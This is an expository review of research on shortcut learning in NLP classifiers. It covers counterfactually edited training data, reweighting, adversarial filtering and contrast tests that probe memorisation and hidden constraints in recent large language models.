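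Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, propose training a model so that a feature's effect on the prediction matches its true average effect on the label, rather than training the model to ignore the feature. Their example is a rating such as "8/10" in the text of a film review. In an otherwise critical review, the rating can mislead a model, but in an ambiguous one it may be the best evidence available. A model that ignored all ratings would do worse on the ambiguous reviews. However, an average effect does not distinguish between the two kinds of review, so the model still has to learn from the context when to rely on the rating.

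## Whether changing the training data removes shortcuts

Because models may learn shortcuts from skewed training data, researchers have tried changing the data by adding edited items, weighting some items more heavily, and removing items that are too easy to predict. These methods usually reduce the skew, but a model trained on the new data may still use the shortcut.

### How edits change a word's link with the label

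In the theory of competency problems, a word becomes biased when the person collecting the data discards negative items that contain it, each with probability *r*. Gardner and colleagues ask what happens to the bias when an editor draws items at random from the resulting dataset, changes them and labels the new versions. For the edited items that contain the word, two probabilities matter:

- The *flip probability*, *e*, is the probability that the editor added the word. With probability 1 − *e*, the pivot already contained it.
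- The *edit sensitivity*, *s*, is the probability that the edit changed the label.

Pivots that contain the word are positive with probability 1/(2 − *r*), and pivots that lack it are positive half of the time. The pivots behind these edited items are therefore positive with probability

*q* = (1 − *e*)/(2 − *r*) + *e*/2.

An edited item is positive if its pivot was positive and the label stayed the same, or if its pivot was negative and the label changed. The probability of this is

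*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*s* = [1 − *r*(*s* − *es* + *e*/2)] / (2 − *r*).

Subtracting 1/2 from this gives the word's remaining bias:

[*r* / (2(2 − *r*))] × (1 − *e*)(1 − 2*s*).

The part in square brackets is the word's bias in the original data, so editing multiplies the bias by (1 − *e*)(1 − 2*s*). The edited data has zero bias only if *r* = 0, *s* = 1/2 or *e* = 1, which is Proposition 1 of *Competency Problems*.

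For example, a word with *r* = 0.5 has a positive share of 67% in the original data. If *e* = 0.2, its positive share among the edited items is 63% when no edits change the label, 50% when half of them do, and 37% when all of them do. In the last case, the word is still biased, but toward the negative label.

The other two solutions are of little use. If *r* = 0, there was no bias to remove, and if *e* = 1 for every word, the edited text would share no words with its pivot. Gardner and colleagues therefore advise editors to change the label about half the time.

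The proposition assumes that the words in an item, the choice of which words to change and the effect on the label are independent of one another. Real edits violate this assumption because editors choose words that suit the new label. Suppose an editor starts with unbiased reviews and adds "superb" only when making a negative review positive. Every added "superb" then occurs in a positive review, so the editor has introduced a bias. Gardner and colleagues concede that human editors cannot realistically meet the assumptions. They treat the result as a guideline and recommend checking the edited data for new artifacts.

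The proposition also covers only the edited items. A contrast set keeps the pivots too, which changes the best value of *s*. Suppose that 300 pivots contain a word, that 200 of them are positive, and that the editor always leaves the word in place. If every edit changes the label, 100 of the edited items are positive and 200 are negative, so the combined data has 300 of each. If only half of the edits change the label, the edited items are balanced, but the combined data has 350 positive items and 250 negative ones. Changing every label is therefore best when the pivots stay in the data.

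Gardner and colleagues compared the edited texts in two of the 2020 contrast sets with the originals. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, many words in the original questions were associated with the answer "yes", but almost none of the words in the edited questions were artifacts. The median edit sensitivity was 0.43, which should reduce a bias to about a seventh of its original size or less. In the IMDb film reviews, the edit sensitivity was 1.00, and the edited reviews looked as biased as the originals.

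Both results fit the formula, but the evidence from BoolQ is weak. If most of the original questions had the answer "yes", nearly every word would be associated with "yes" without any bias specific to the word. BoolQ also has only 339 edited questions, so few words occur often enough to count as artifacts. The IMDb edits could still be useful, because the analysis left out the pivots, which would have balanced the untouched words.

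### Training on pivots and edits together

Counterfactually augmented data combines original training items with versions edited to have a different label. Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers edit film reviews and SNLI pairs, then tested whether training on the combined data makes models less dependent on shortcuts. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of their sentiment models.

| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
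|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| About 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,707 original and 1,707 edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

In linear models trained on the original reviews, "romantic" predicted a positive review and "horror" a negative one. Editors had no reason to change these words, so in the edited reviews they appeared with the opposite labels. The linear classifier trained only on edited reviews did badly on the originals, as one would expect if the unchanged words now predicted the wrong label. In the combined data, these words no longer predicted the label. Training on both kinds of review largely solved the problem and lowered the score on the original test by less than two points.

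The edited test reviews came from the same crowd workers as the edited training reviews, so a model could also have learned the workers' habits. Kaushik and colleagues therefore tested the models on other kinds of text. BERT trained on the combined data scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of original reviews. It also gained about four points on both tweets and Yelp reviews. Across five types of model and the three kinds of text, the combined data was better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

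These comparisons use equal numbers of reviews, but the edited reviews cost more. An edit took about five minutes of paid work, whereas IMDb already had tens of thousands of labelled reviews. BERT trained on about 19,000 original reviews and no edits scored 88.3% on the edited test. Adding the 1,707 edits raised this to 93.9% and left the score on the original test unchanged at 93.2%.

For SNLI, the workers made four edited versions of each pair by rewriting the premise once for each of the other two labels and doing the same for the hypothesis. Three of the five resulting pairs share a hypothesis but have different labels, so that hypothesis alone is not enough to determine the label. A classifier that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2% on the original test set after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, and 44.0% after training on 8,300 pairs that included the edits. Always choosing the most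 common label would have scored 34.7%, so the edits removed much, but not all, of what the hypotheses revealed about the labels.

### Why the gains did not carry over to NLI

A model can lose one shortcut without getting better at the task. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa either on the 8,300 pairs from Kaushik and colleagues or on random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They tested it on MultiNLI, whose premises come from many more kinds of text. Adding the edited pairs gave better results than training on the 1,700 original pairs alone, but the edits helped no more than the same number of new examples.

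The edited data was also less varied, containing about 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data. On most of Huang and colleagues' specialised tests, models trained on the two kinds of data performed similarly. The exception was a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the right answer unchanged. On that test, the model trained on edited data did worse than the one trained on ordinary pairs, and worse even than the one trained only on the pivots.

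Khashabi and colleagues had found much the same for BoolQ, where edited data helped only if edits cost much less than new questions. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that crowd workers take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one. They see no obvious benefit in collecting edits this way for training, but still recommend them for testing.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, and an editor turns the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now occurs with both labels, just as "horror" does in the film reviews. But "two" matters to the task, since changing it to "three" would also produce a contradiction. Pairing an item with its edit balances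 every word the editor leaves alone across the labels, whether or not the word is relevant.

They prove a version of this for a simple linear model whose inputs include both relevant and irrelevant features. If the edits change all the relevant features, the model learns to ignore the irrelevant ones, but if they change only some, it also learns to ignore the relevant features that were left unchanged. When the relevant and irrelevant features have equal total strength, such partial edits do more harm than good if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal.

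To test this on real data, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type. They trained a RoBERTa model on 700 pivots with 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a RoBERTa model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent on several types of edit.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
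| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

For the types in the table, training on one type of edit improved accuracy on that type and reduced it on the others. There were exceptions elsewhere. Training on inserted words also helped with deleted words. Training on rewritten phrases, a broad category that overlaps with the others, helped with replaced, inserted and deleted words, but slightly reduced accuracy on rewritten phrases. On BoolQ, by contrast, training on replaced words beat ordinary data on every type of edit tested. When Joshi and He increased the number of edit types while keeping the number of SNLI examples at 1,400, accuracy on MultiNLI rose, which supports their view that the problem is a lack of variety.

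The model and the amount of data matter too. The SNLI edits helped on MultiNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Trained on the full edited dataset, BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI, compared with 59.7% when trained on the same amount of ordinary data. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the edited data and 73.8% with the ordinary data. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text and could probably learn more from the ordinary examples. This may partly explain why Kaushik and colleagues saw gains that Huang and colleagues did not. It may also be because film reviews are long, so one edited review usually changes several relevant phrases.

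The edits also strengthened two well-known shortcuts. Hypotheses containing a negation were labelled "contradiction" more often in the edited data than in the original pairs, presumably because adding "not" is a quick way to contradict a sentence. Pairs in which the premise contains more than 90% of the hypothesis's words were more often labelled "entailment". Joshi and He tested models on MultiNLI items that contain a negation but are not contradictions. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edited data. The stronger link between negation and contradiction probably also explains the poor result in Huang and colleagues' negation test.

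More varied edits might avoid some of these problems. Howard and colleagues used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely than the crowd workers had. In some settings, training on these edits worked better than training on the human ones. When people write the text, Gardner and colleagues suggest prompting them with pictures instead of text, or giving them random words to include. A random word starts with no link to the label, although writers could still use it differently for different labels.

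### Reweighting the existing data

Reweighting uses only existing items, so it doesn't add editors' habits to the data. Each training item gets a weight, and an item with weight 2 counts twice as much as one with weight 1. Serrano and colleagues used an optimisation program to choose weights that would simultaneously make all labels equally common for nearly every word that occurred at least 100 times. This covered between 3,770 and 6,854 words per dataset.

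They then trained RoBERTa on the reweighted data and used their permutation test to check whether its errors were still concentrated on items where a skewed word has an unusual label. Suppose eight items have the usual label, two do not, and the model gets only those two wrong. Two errors can fall among ten items in 45 ways, so the probability of this result by chance is 1 in 45.

The table shows how far the label shares are from an even split on average, in percentage points, before and after reweighting. The last column shows the highest probability from three training runs, also before and after reweighting. A very low probability is strong evidence that the model relies on the words.

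| Dataset | Imbalance, single words | Imbalance, word pairs | Highest probability in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.7 → 4.0 | 5.9 → 12.2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ → 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 15.4 → 4.7 | 21.5 → 22.4 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ → 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 4.2 → 1.2 | 13.4 → 17.3 | 0.05 → 0.76 |
| MultiNLI | 2.2 → 8.4 | – | – |

Reweighting reduced the imbalance of single words in three of the four datasets. It increased the imbalance in MultiNLI, perhaps because there was little to remove, and Serrano and colleagues did not use that dataset further. On SNLI and QQP, the models still clearly relied on the skewed words after reweighting. On QNLI, the evidence of this reliance was weak to begin with and disappeared after reweighting.

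RoBERTa's pretraining cannot be the only cause of the remaining bias, because small networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data also showed very strong evidence of it on all three datasets.

Another possible cause is that reweighting adds no new examples. In SNLI, 2,368 of the items containing "nobody" are contradictions and 13 are not. To balance the word exactly using these items alone, each of the 13 would have to count about 364 times as much as each contradiction. The model would still see only 13 examples of "nobody" with another label, and some might be mislabelled.

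The heavy weights can also make word pairs more skewed. If one item counts hundreds of times, so does every pair of words in it, and those pairs become associated with the item's label. Serrano and colleagues checked 200 random word pairs in each of the three datasets and found that the average imbalance had risen in all of them. They suggest that a model could relearn the old bias through these pairs, but they did not test this directly.

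They conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias in models. Their results support a narrower claim, because they tried only one way of choosing weights. On SNLI, the weighting removed less than a third of the average imbalance, so some remaining bias is to be expected, although the imbalance fell much more for many of the most skewed words. QQP is better evidence for their conclusion, since the imbalance fell by about 70% and the models were still biased. But the probabilities do not show how much the bias affected accuracy, so the models may have improved more than the test suggests.

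### Filtering out predictable items

Editing and reweighting both rely on someone to decide what to change or balance. AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", looks for predictable items without a list of suspicious words. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI as follows:

1. They trained RoBERTa on a tenth of the data, set that tenth aside, and used the model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers.
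2. They split the items at random many times. Each time, they trained a simple linear classifier on one part and had it predict the labels of the other.
3. For each item, they calculated how often the classifiers had predicted its label correctly.
4. They removed the most predictable items and repeated the process with the rest.

This reduced SNLI from about 550,000 training items to 182,000. The next table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the three groups of HANS items in which shared words wrongly suggest entailment.

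| Training data | Same words, different order | Unbroken stretch of the premise | Complete phrase or clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 items | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered 182,000 items | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

The filtered data did better than the full dataset, even though it had only a third of the items. The last figure varied widely between training runs (a standard deviation of 15 points), and two of the three scores are still below 50%. On a broader collection of diagnostic NLI items, filtering helped with some skills and hurt with others.

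The filter may also remove sound items that are predictable simply because they are easy, as Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge. It may keep a larger share of mislabelled items too, since a classifier will seldom predict their wrong labels. With a stricter filter that kept 92,000 items, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original SNLI to 62.6% on the filtered version, but human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%.

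In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) try to separate difficult items from mislabelled ones. They train a model on the full dataset and record the probability it gives each item's gold label after every pass through the data. The average of these probabilities is the item's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. For example, an item with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9 has a confidence of 0.6 and a variability of about 0.31.

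Most items have high confidence and low variability, which makes them easy for the model. Items with low confidence and low variability are hard, and many are mislabelled. Items with high variability are called "ambiguous" because the probability the model gives the correct label keeps changing during training. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the most ambiguous third of each dataset. The table gives the best accuracy from three runs, in percent.

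| Training data | SNLI test | Diagnostic items after SNLI | MultiNLI validation | Diagnostic items after MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 92.0 | 61.8 | 90.2 | 65.0 |
| Random third | 91.3 | 60.4 | 89.8 | 64.6 |
| Most ambiguous third | 92.2 | 63.5 | 90.1 | 66.9 |

The gains on the diagnostic items are small, but scores on the ordinary tests barely fall. Training still needs some easy items, though. On WinoGrande, a collection of Winograd-style problems, training failed when the researchers kept only the most ambiguous items and these made up less than a quarter of the data. Adding back a few easy items fixed this.

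Gardner and colleagues later applied their *z*-test to the ambiguous part of SNLI. After balancing the labels, they found far fewer artifacts than in a random sample of the same size. Swayamdipta and colleagues had not selected items by their words, so this is some evidence that data with fewer single-word artifacts leads to better models. But the ambiguous items differ from the others in many ways, and any of these differences could have caused the improvement. Gardner and colleagues also warn that filtering can remove too much data. If nearly every item with "nobody" has the same label, a filter may remove nearly all of those items, and the model will not learn how to interpret the word.

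### Writing new data and filtering that

One way to avoid losing so much data is to generate new items before filtering. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write labeled NLI sentence pairs, then discarded those to whose labels a strong NLI model assigned low confidence. They filtered the remaining pairs in batches, rejecting any pair with a feature that was among the most skewed in the data accepted so far. The features were the same ones they used in their *z*-test, from single words to sentence length.

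At first, this second filter removed about 85% of the pairs generated from SNLI, because GPT-2 had learned the same shortcuts from its training data. Wu and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 further to avoid the skewed features. In the version shown below, they added the filtered pairs to all of MultiNLI. The "hard" items are those that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and all figures are percentages.

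| Model | HANS, before | HANS, after | Hard MultiNLI, before | Hard MultiNLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 54.4 | 62.6 | 76.4 | 79.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.2 | 76.2 | 81.7 | 83.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 75.7 | 78.7 | 85.4 | 85.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 76.3 | 79.1 | 86.4 | 86.4 |

All four models improved on HANS, but the stronger models gained less, and there was almost no gain on the hard MultiNLI items. Some of the improvement may come from having more data, since the new dataset was nearly twice as large as the old one.

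### Newer language models

Most of these experiments used BERT or RoBERTa, which are small and old by current standards. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* covers six newer models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the best current models. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. Each solution came with a user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". In the skewed training data, one opinion accompanied 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones. The test data reversed this. In the other task, the models decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the planted shortcut was the person's gender.

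The study compared training on skewed data with training on data in which the cue was equally common with both labels. It also tested a method that does not change the trained model. This method creates a version of each test item for every value of the cue, such as one with a man and one with a woman, and averages the model's predictions across the versions. The table gives the probability that a model correctly ranks a random item with one label above a random item with the other. Guessing scores 0.5.

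| Task and training method | Skewed data | Balanced data | Skewed data, with edits at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, trained on the whole text | 0.062 | 0.688 | 0.725 |
| Maths, trained on the label only | 0.077 | 0.791 | 0.676 |
| Occupation, trained on the whole text | 0.271 | 0.938 | 0.930 |
| Occupation, trained on the label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Balanced data largely solved the problem here, unlike in the study by Serrano and colleagues. The task was much easier, though, because the researchers had to balance a single known cue instead of thousands of overlapping words. The edits at test time worked about as well in three of the four cases, but they also require knowing the cue in advance.

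These models also use shortcuts that do not come from the fine-tuning data. Without any fine-tuning, they scored only 0.113 on the same maths test because they tended to follow the user's opinion. Users cannot rebalance the data that produced this tendency, but edits at test time raised the score to 0.609.

The stage of training at which a model sees the corrective data may also matter. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses "counterfactual" differently, for questions that ask a model to reason from a premise that may conflict with what it has learned. Fine-tuning on such questions taught the model various shortcuts, and it did not do well on all three parts of the test. Fine-tuning worked perfectly on a control task that did not require the model to override its knowledge, so the problem did not come from fine-tuning in general. When the researchers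 instead included counterfactual examples in pretraining, accuracy was good on all types of counterfactual question. They pretrained this model on an artificial network of facts, so the result may not hold for models pretrained on ordinary text.

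## Contrast tests on large language models

Researchers had to train BERT and RoBERTa on a dataset before testing them on it, so the models could learn the cues from the training examples. People mostly skip this step with large language models and instead write a prompt, an instruction that may include a few worked examples. If a prompted model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, it did not necessarily learn this from the training part of an NLI dataset. It may have learned it from the general text used in pretraining, or the wording of the prompt may suggest the wrong answer. The model may also have memorised the test item, since many datasets have been on the web for years.

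Memorisation can look like a shortcut. A model that remembers an original test item and its gold label may give the same answer after an edit that changes the correct label, just as a model that relies on an unchanged word would. Both models would fail the pair, so contrast consistency can't distinguish them. If the pretraining data also contained the edited versions, a model could get the whole contrast set right from memory. Researchers therefore need another check, such as testing the model on new items written after its training ended.

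### From fine-tuned to prompted models

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, trained 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, to decide whether two questions are duplicates. Every model scored above 89% on the ordinary test set. On 53 CheckList tests of simple skills, such as handling negation, one of the smaller models averaged only 51%. Each model reached 95% accuracy on fewer than 45% of these tests, and on seven of them no model scored above 60%. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and on some tests a larger model did worse than a smaller one from the same family.

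They then prompted Flan-T5-11B with an instruction and eight worked examples, and tested it on most of the text-only contrast sets from 2020 and on CondaQA. This model is halfway between the two approaches, because its developers had already trained it on the training data of every dataset except CondaQA. Its consistency was much lower than its score on the original items. It was far more consistent than the 2020 models on ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDb, but its consistency was high only on IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, it scored better than the 2020 models on the original items but was no more consistent.

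Adding explanations to the examples in the prompt, so that the model also explained its own answers, did not raise consistency on any dataset. Sampling several explanations and taking the most common answer helped only on MC-TACO and MATRES. These results are weak evidence about current models, many of which have been trained extensively to reason before answering. In GPT-5.4, for example, reasoning mode had large effects on consistency, both good and bad.

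### New items that no model had seen

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models on NLI items with all the nouns removed. Without nouns, many of the items are difficult or impossible for people to label. A model that still does well may have memorised the items from its training data, or it may be using cues in the remaining words.

To compare models, they calculate how much of a model's above-chance accuracy survives:

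*R* = 100 × (*s*₁ − *c*) / (*s*₀ − *c*).

Here *s*₀ is the accuracy on intact items, *s*₁ the accuracy after words are removed, and *c* the accuracy expected from guessing. With three labels, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% gives an *R* of about 65%. Where possible, *R* is also corrected for a model's tendency to favour one answer when the text is damaged. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MultiNLI items with nouns removed, and the correction raised its *R* from 22% to 49%.

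The seven models that answered directly kept between 36% and 70% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI. On ANLI, for which people wrote hypotheses meant to fool strong models, they kept only 14% to 29%. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%), but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on only 400 items per task.

MultiNLI has been public since 2018, so memorisation could explain the difference. Three checks found no support for this:

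- Qwen3.8-27B filled in hidden words from ANLI nearly as often as hidden words from MultiNLI.
- OLMo 3 32B found the rarest words in two of the three parts of ANLI more predictable than those in the other datasets, probably because these parts use passages from Wikipedia.
- A search of the public pretraining data of an earlier OLMo model found 72% of the premises from the first part of ANLI, but only 21% of those from MultiNLI.

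If memorised text were the explanation, models should also do better on items whose premises appear in the pretraining data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 80 such comparisons and found a clear difference in seven, not all in the same direction. Chance alone would produce about four such differences. However, the search could not detect paraphrased copies, and most of the other models' pretraining data are not public.

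The researchers therefore also created 368 new items. The premises come from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, and GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick wrote the hypotheses for most of the items. In 168 items, the hypotheses follow MultiNLI's instructions and examples. For another 148, the instructions ruled out well-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 pair old and new versions of sentences from Wikipedia articles. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the items where the volunteers' labels matched those answers.

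The table shows *R* in percent for the two main groups.

| Model | No nouns, MultiNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
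| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

With nouns removed, all seven models kept more of their accuracy on the items in MultiNLI's style than on the other items. When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven kept less of it on the MultiNLI-style items. This second edit removes words such as "not" and "never", which are among the strongest cues in MultiNLI. Both results fit the shortcut explanation, and memorisation cannot account for them because the items were new.

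The eight results are not fully independent, because all the models were tested on the same items. Most items were checked by only one volunteer each. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, so cues are not the only difference between the groups.

The experiment shows that models can use these cues when most of the useful information has been removed, not that they rely on them when reading whole sentences. All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-free items, so they could do the task without the best-known cues. Their scores on the intact items in MultiNLI's style were 1 to 5 points higher. Some of the difference may come from the cues, but with about 150 items in each group, much of it could be chance. Label-changing pairs of readable sentences would be a better test.

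### Hidden constraints

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that answering "drive" is not good evidence of understanding either. A model may simply default to driving as the safer recommendation. A tester can check this by asking about going to the same car wash to buy a gift card, when walking is the sensible choice.

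Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 contrast pairs. In one version of each pair, an unstated practical constraint applies, and in the other, a small edit removes it. For example, they changed a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. Five people judged each version, and a pair qualified only if the edit reversed the action that people preferred. The researchers fixed the pairs before showing them to any model, as Gardner and colleagues recommend. They then asked ten models to choose between two actions, seven times for each version.

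Let *p*₁ be the probability that a model chooses the cautious action (such as driving) when the constraint applies, and *p*₀ the probability that it does so when the constraint is absent. Its average accuracy on both versions is

(*p*₁ + 1 − *p*₀) / 2.

A test with only the first version measures *p*₁, which is higher than the average accuracy by (*p*₀ − (1 − *p*₁)) / 2. It therefore overstates the accuracy of any model that applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones, as all ten models did. The table gives percentages for six of them.

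| Model | Cautious action, constraint present | Cautious action, constraint absent | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96 | 12 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 91.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 80.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 70.5 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 93.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first in the first column but fourth on average accuracy. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, its usual answer was the cautious one in both versions. Llama 4 Scout erred in both directions, choosing the cautious action both times in 39 scenarios and the other action both times in 19. The human figures are probably too high, because the pairs were selected using the same people's judgements. These model versions date from July 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared.

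The models still often failed when an object had to be at the destination. They chose the right action 73% of the time on average in these cases, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of constraint. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they correctly chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

A separate experiment suggests why. Li and colleagues gave seven open models the car-wash question with distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model preferred walking. If a model had inferred that the car must be there, distance should not matter. But every model's preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car only lowered the preference by a roughly constant amount. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at every distance, but only because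 it had little preference for walking to begin with.

This result is consistent with a shortcut learned in pretraining, since the researchers did not train any of these models on walk-or-drive questions, but it does not show which text produced the shortcut. The researchers acknowledge that a model could score higher when the constraint applies because it has memorised the viral question. Pairing the questions partly guards against this, because a model that had only memorised "drive" would get the gift-card version wrong.

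Pairing also changes the assessment of prompts that seem to help. The researchers tested three instructions on four models, including asking the model to think step by step and asking it to list what must be true for the goal to succeed. Only one of the twelve combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement, and it was small. Listing the conditions left GPT-5.4's accuracy almost unchanged when the constraint was present, but it made the model apply absent constraints about 5 percentage points more often, which a test without the constraint-free version would have missed.

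Automatic grading needs the same care. When a model acting as grader was given a description of the hidden constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the version without the constraint as wrong. When it was given only the question, the right answer and the response, it made no mistakes in 480 cases.

### Edited versions of familiar problems

Mathematics and programming problems are often available online with their solutions, so a model may have memorized how to solve them. In *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students edited 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a public collection of competition problems, writing two versions of each. The simple edit, usually a change to a number, preserves the original method of solution. The hard edit changes little of the text but makes the original method fail. Both edits change the answer.

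In one problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 groups of three, and ten of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people speak in order, and the first and third speakers must both sit next to the second. There are 720 ways to choose the three speakers in order. The second speaker can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can speak in either order, so 20 of the 720 qualify and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new condition to the original one and answered 1/12.

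The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the 18 models. All of them are from early 2025 or earlier, so these scores are not evidence about current models.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
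| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

In one of several checks for memorisation, the researchers compared models' scores on problems from the training and test parts of MATH. MetaMath 13B solved 32% of the original training problems but only 5% of the test problems, and its score on the training problems fell to 7% after a simple edit. This strongly suggests memorisation. o1-mini scored about the same on both parts (94% and 95%), but this comparison cannot detect memorisation by a model that had seen both.

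Because every edit changed the answer, Huang and colleagues could also count how often a model gave the old one. On the hard edits, old answers made up less than 10% of the errors for 15 of the 18 models. The exceptions were o1-mini and two Gemini models, all among the strongest. Models that gave the old answer had more often overlooked a changed condition, and had rarely recited an old solution. In a sample of 20 errors per model, the researchers attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorised methods or assumptions. The percentages are rough because the samples are small.

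The rest of the drop may have little to do with shortcuts. The hard versions were designed to need more advanced mathematics, and the study has no human scores to show how much harder they are. The results on simple edits are easier to interpret, and most of the models lost only a few points on them.

The experiment also shows how a prompt can create a shortcut. When the researchers put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, nearly all the models did better on the simple edits. On the hard edits, the example helped with some problems and misled the models on others. For the large commercial models, newly solved problems equalled 24% to 40% of the number they had previously got wrong, and new errors equalled 18% to 40% of that same number. The net gain was under five points for most models.

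Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, made similar edits to 50 LeetCode programming problems. They tested GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning, and two Gemini 2.5 models. One kind of edit reversed a key word, for example changing "max" to "min", and they applied up to ten such edits in succession. They ran each program the models wrote on the tests for the original problem. If a program still passed, the model had probably ignored the edit.

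Programs still passed in 46% of cases. To check whether the models recognised familiar problems by the name of the function they had to write, the researchers replaced the name with a neutral one, and the pass rate fell to 34%. This suggests that the name had led some models back to the original solution, but it does not prove that they had memorised it, since a programmer might also suspect a typing error if a function's name still contained "max" after the instructions had changed to "min".

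The other 54% include programs that solve neither problem, because any program that fails the original tests counts as having adapted. Before any edits, the models had already failed on about 8% to 15% of the problems. The study would need tests for each edited problem to show how often the models followed the new instructions and whether reasoning helps. After a reversal, the reasoning models passed the original tests 1.6 points more often, a difference that could be due to chance.

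### Edits that should change nothing

The programming study also included edits that deleted text. The models still passed the original tests about 85% of the time, even after what Ismailov and Asanova describe as the loss of 90% of the prompt. However, their procedure deletes a tenth of the remaining text ten times, which would leave about 35% of the prompt. The same models often ignored a word whose meaning had been reversed. Filling gaps from a familiar problem is useful when words are missing but harmful when a word's meaning has been reversed.

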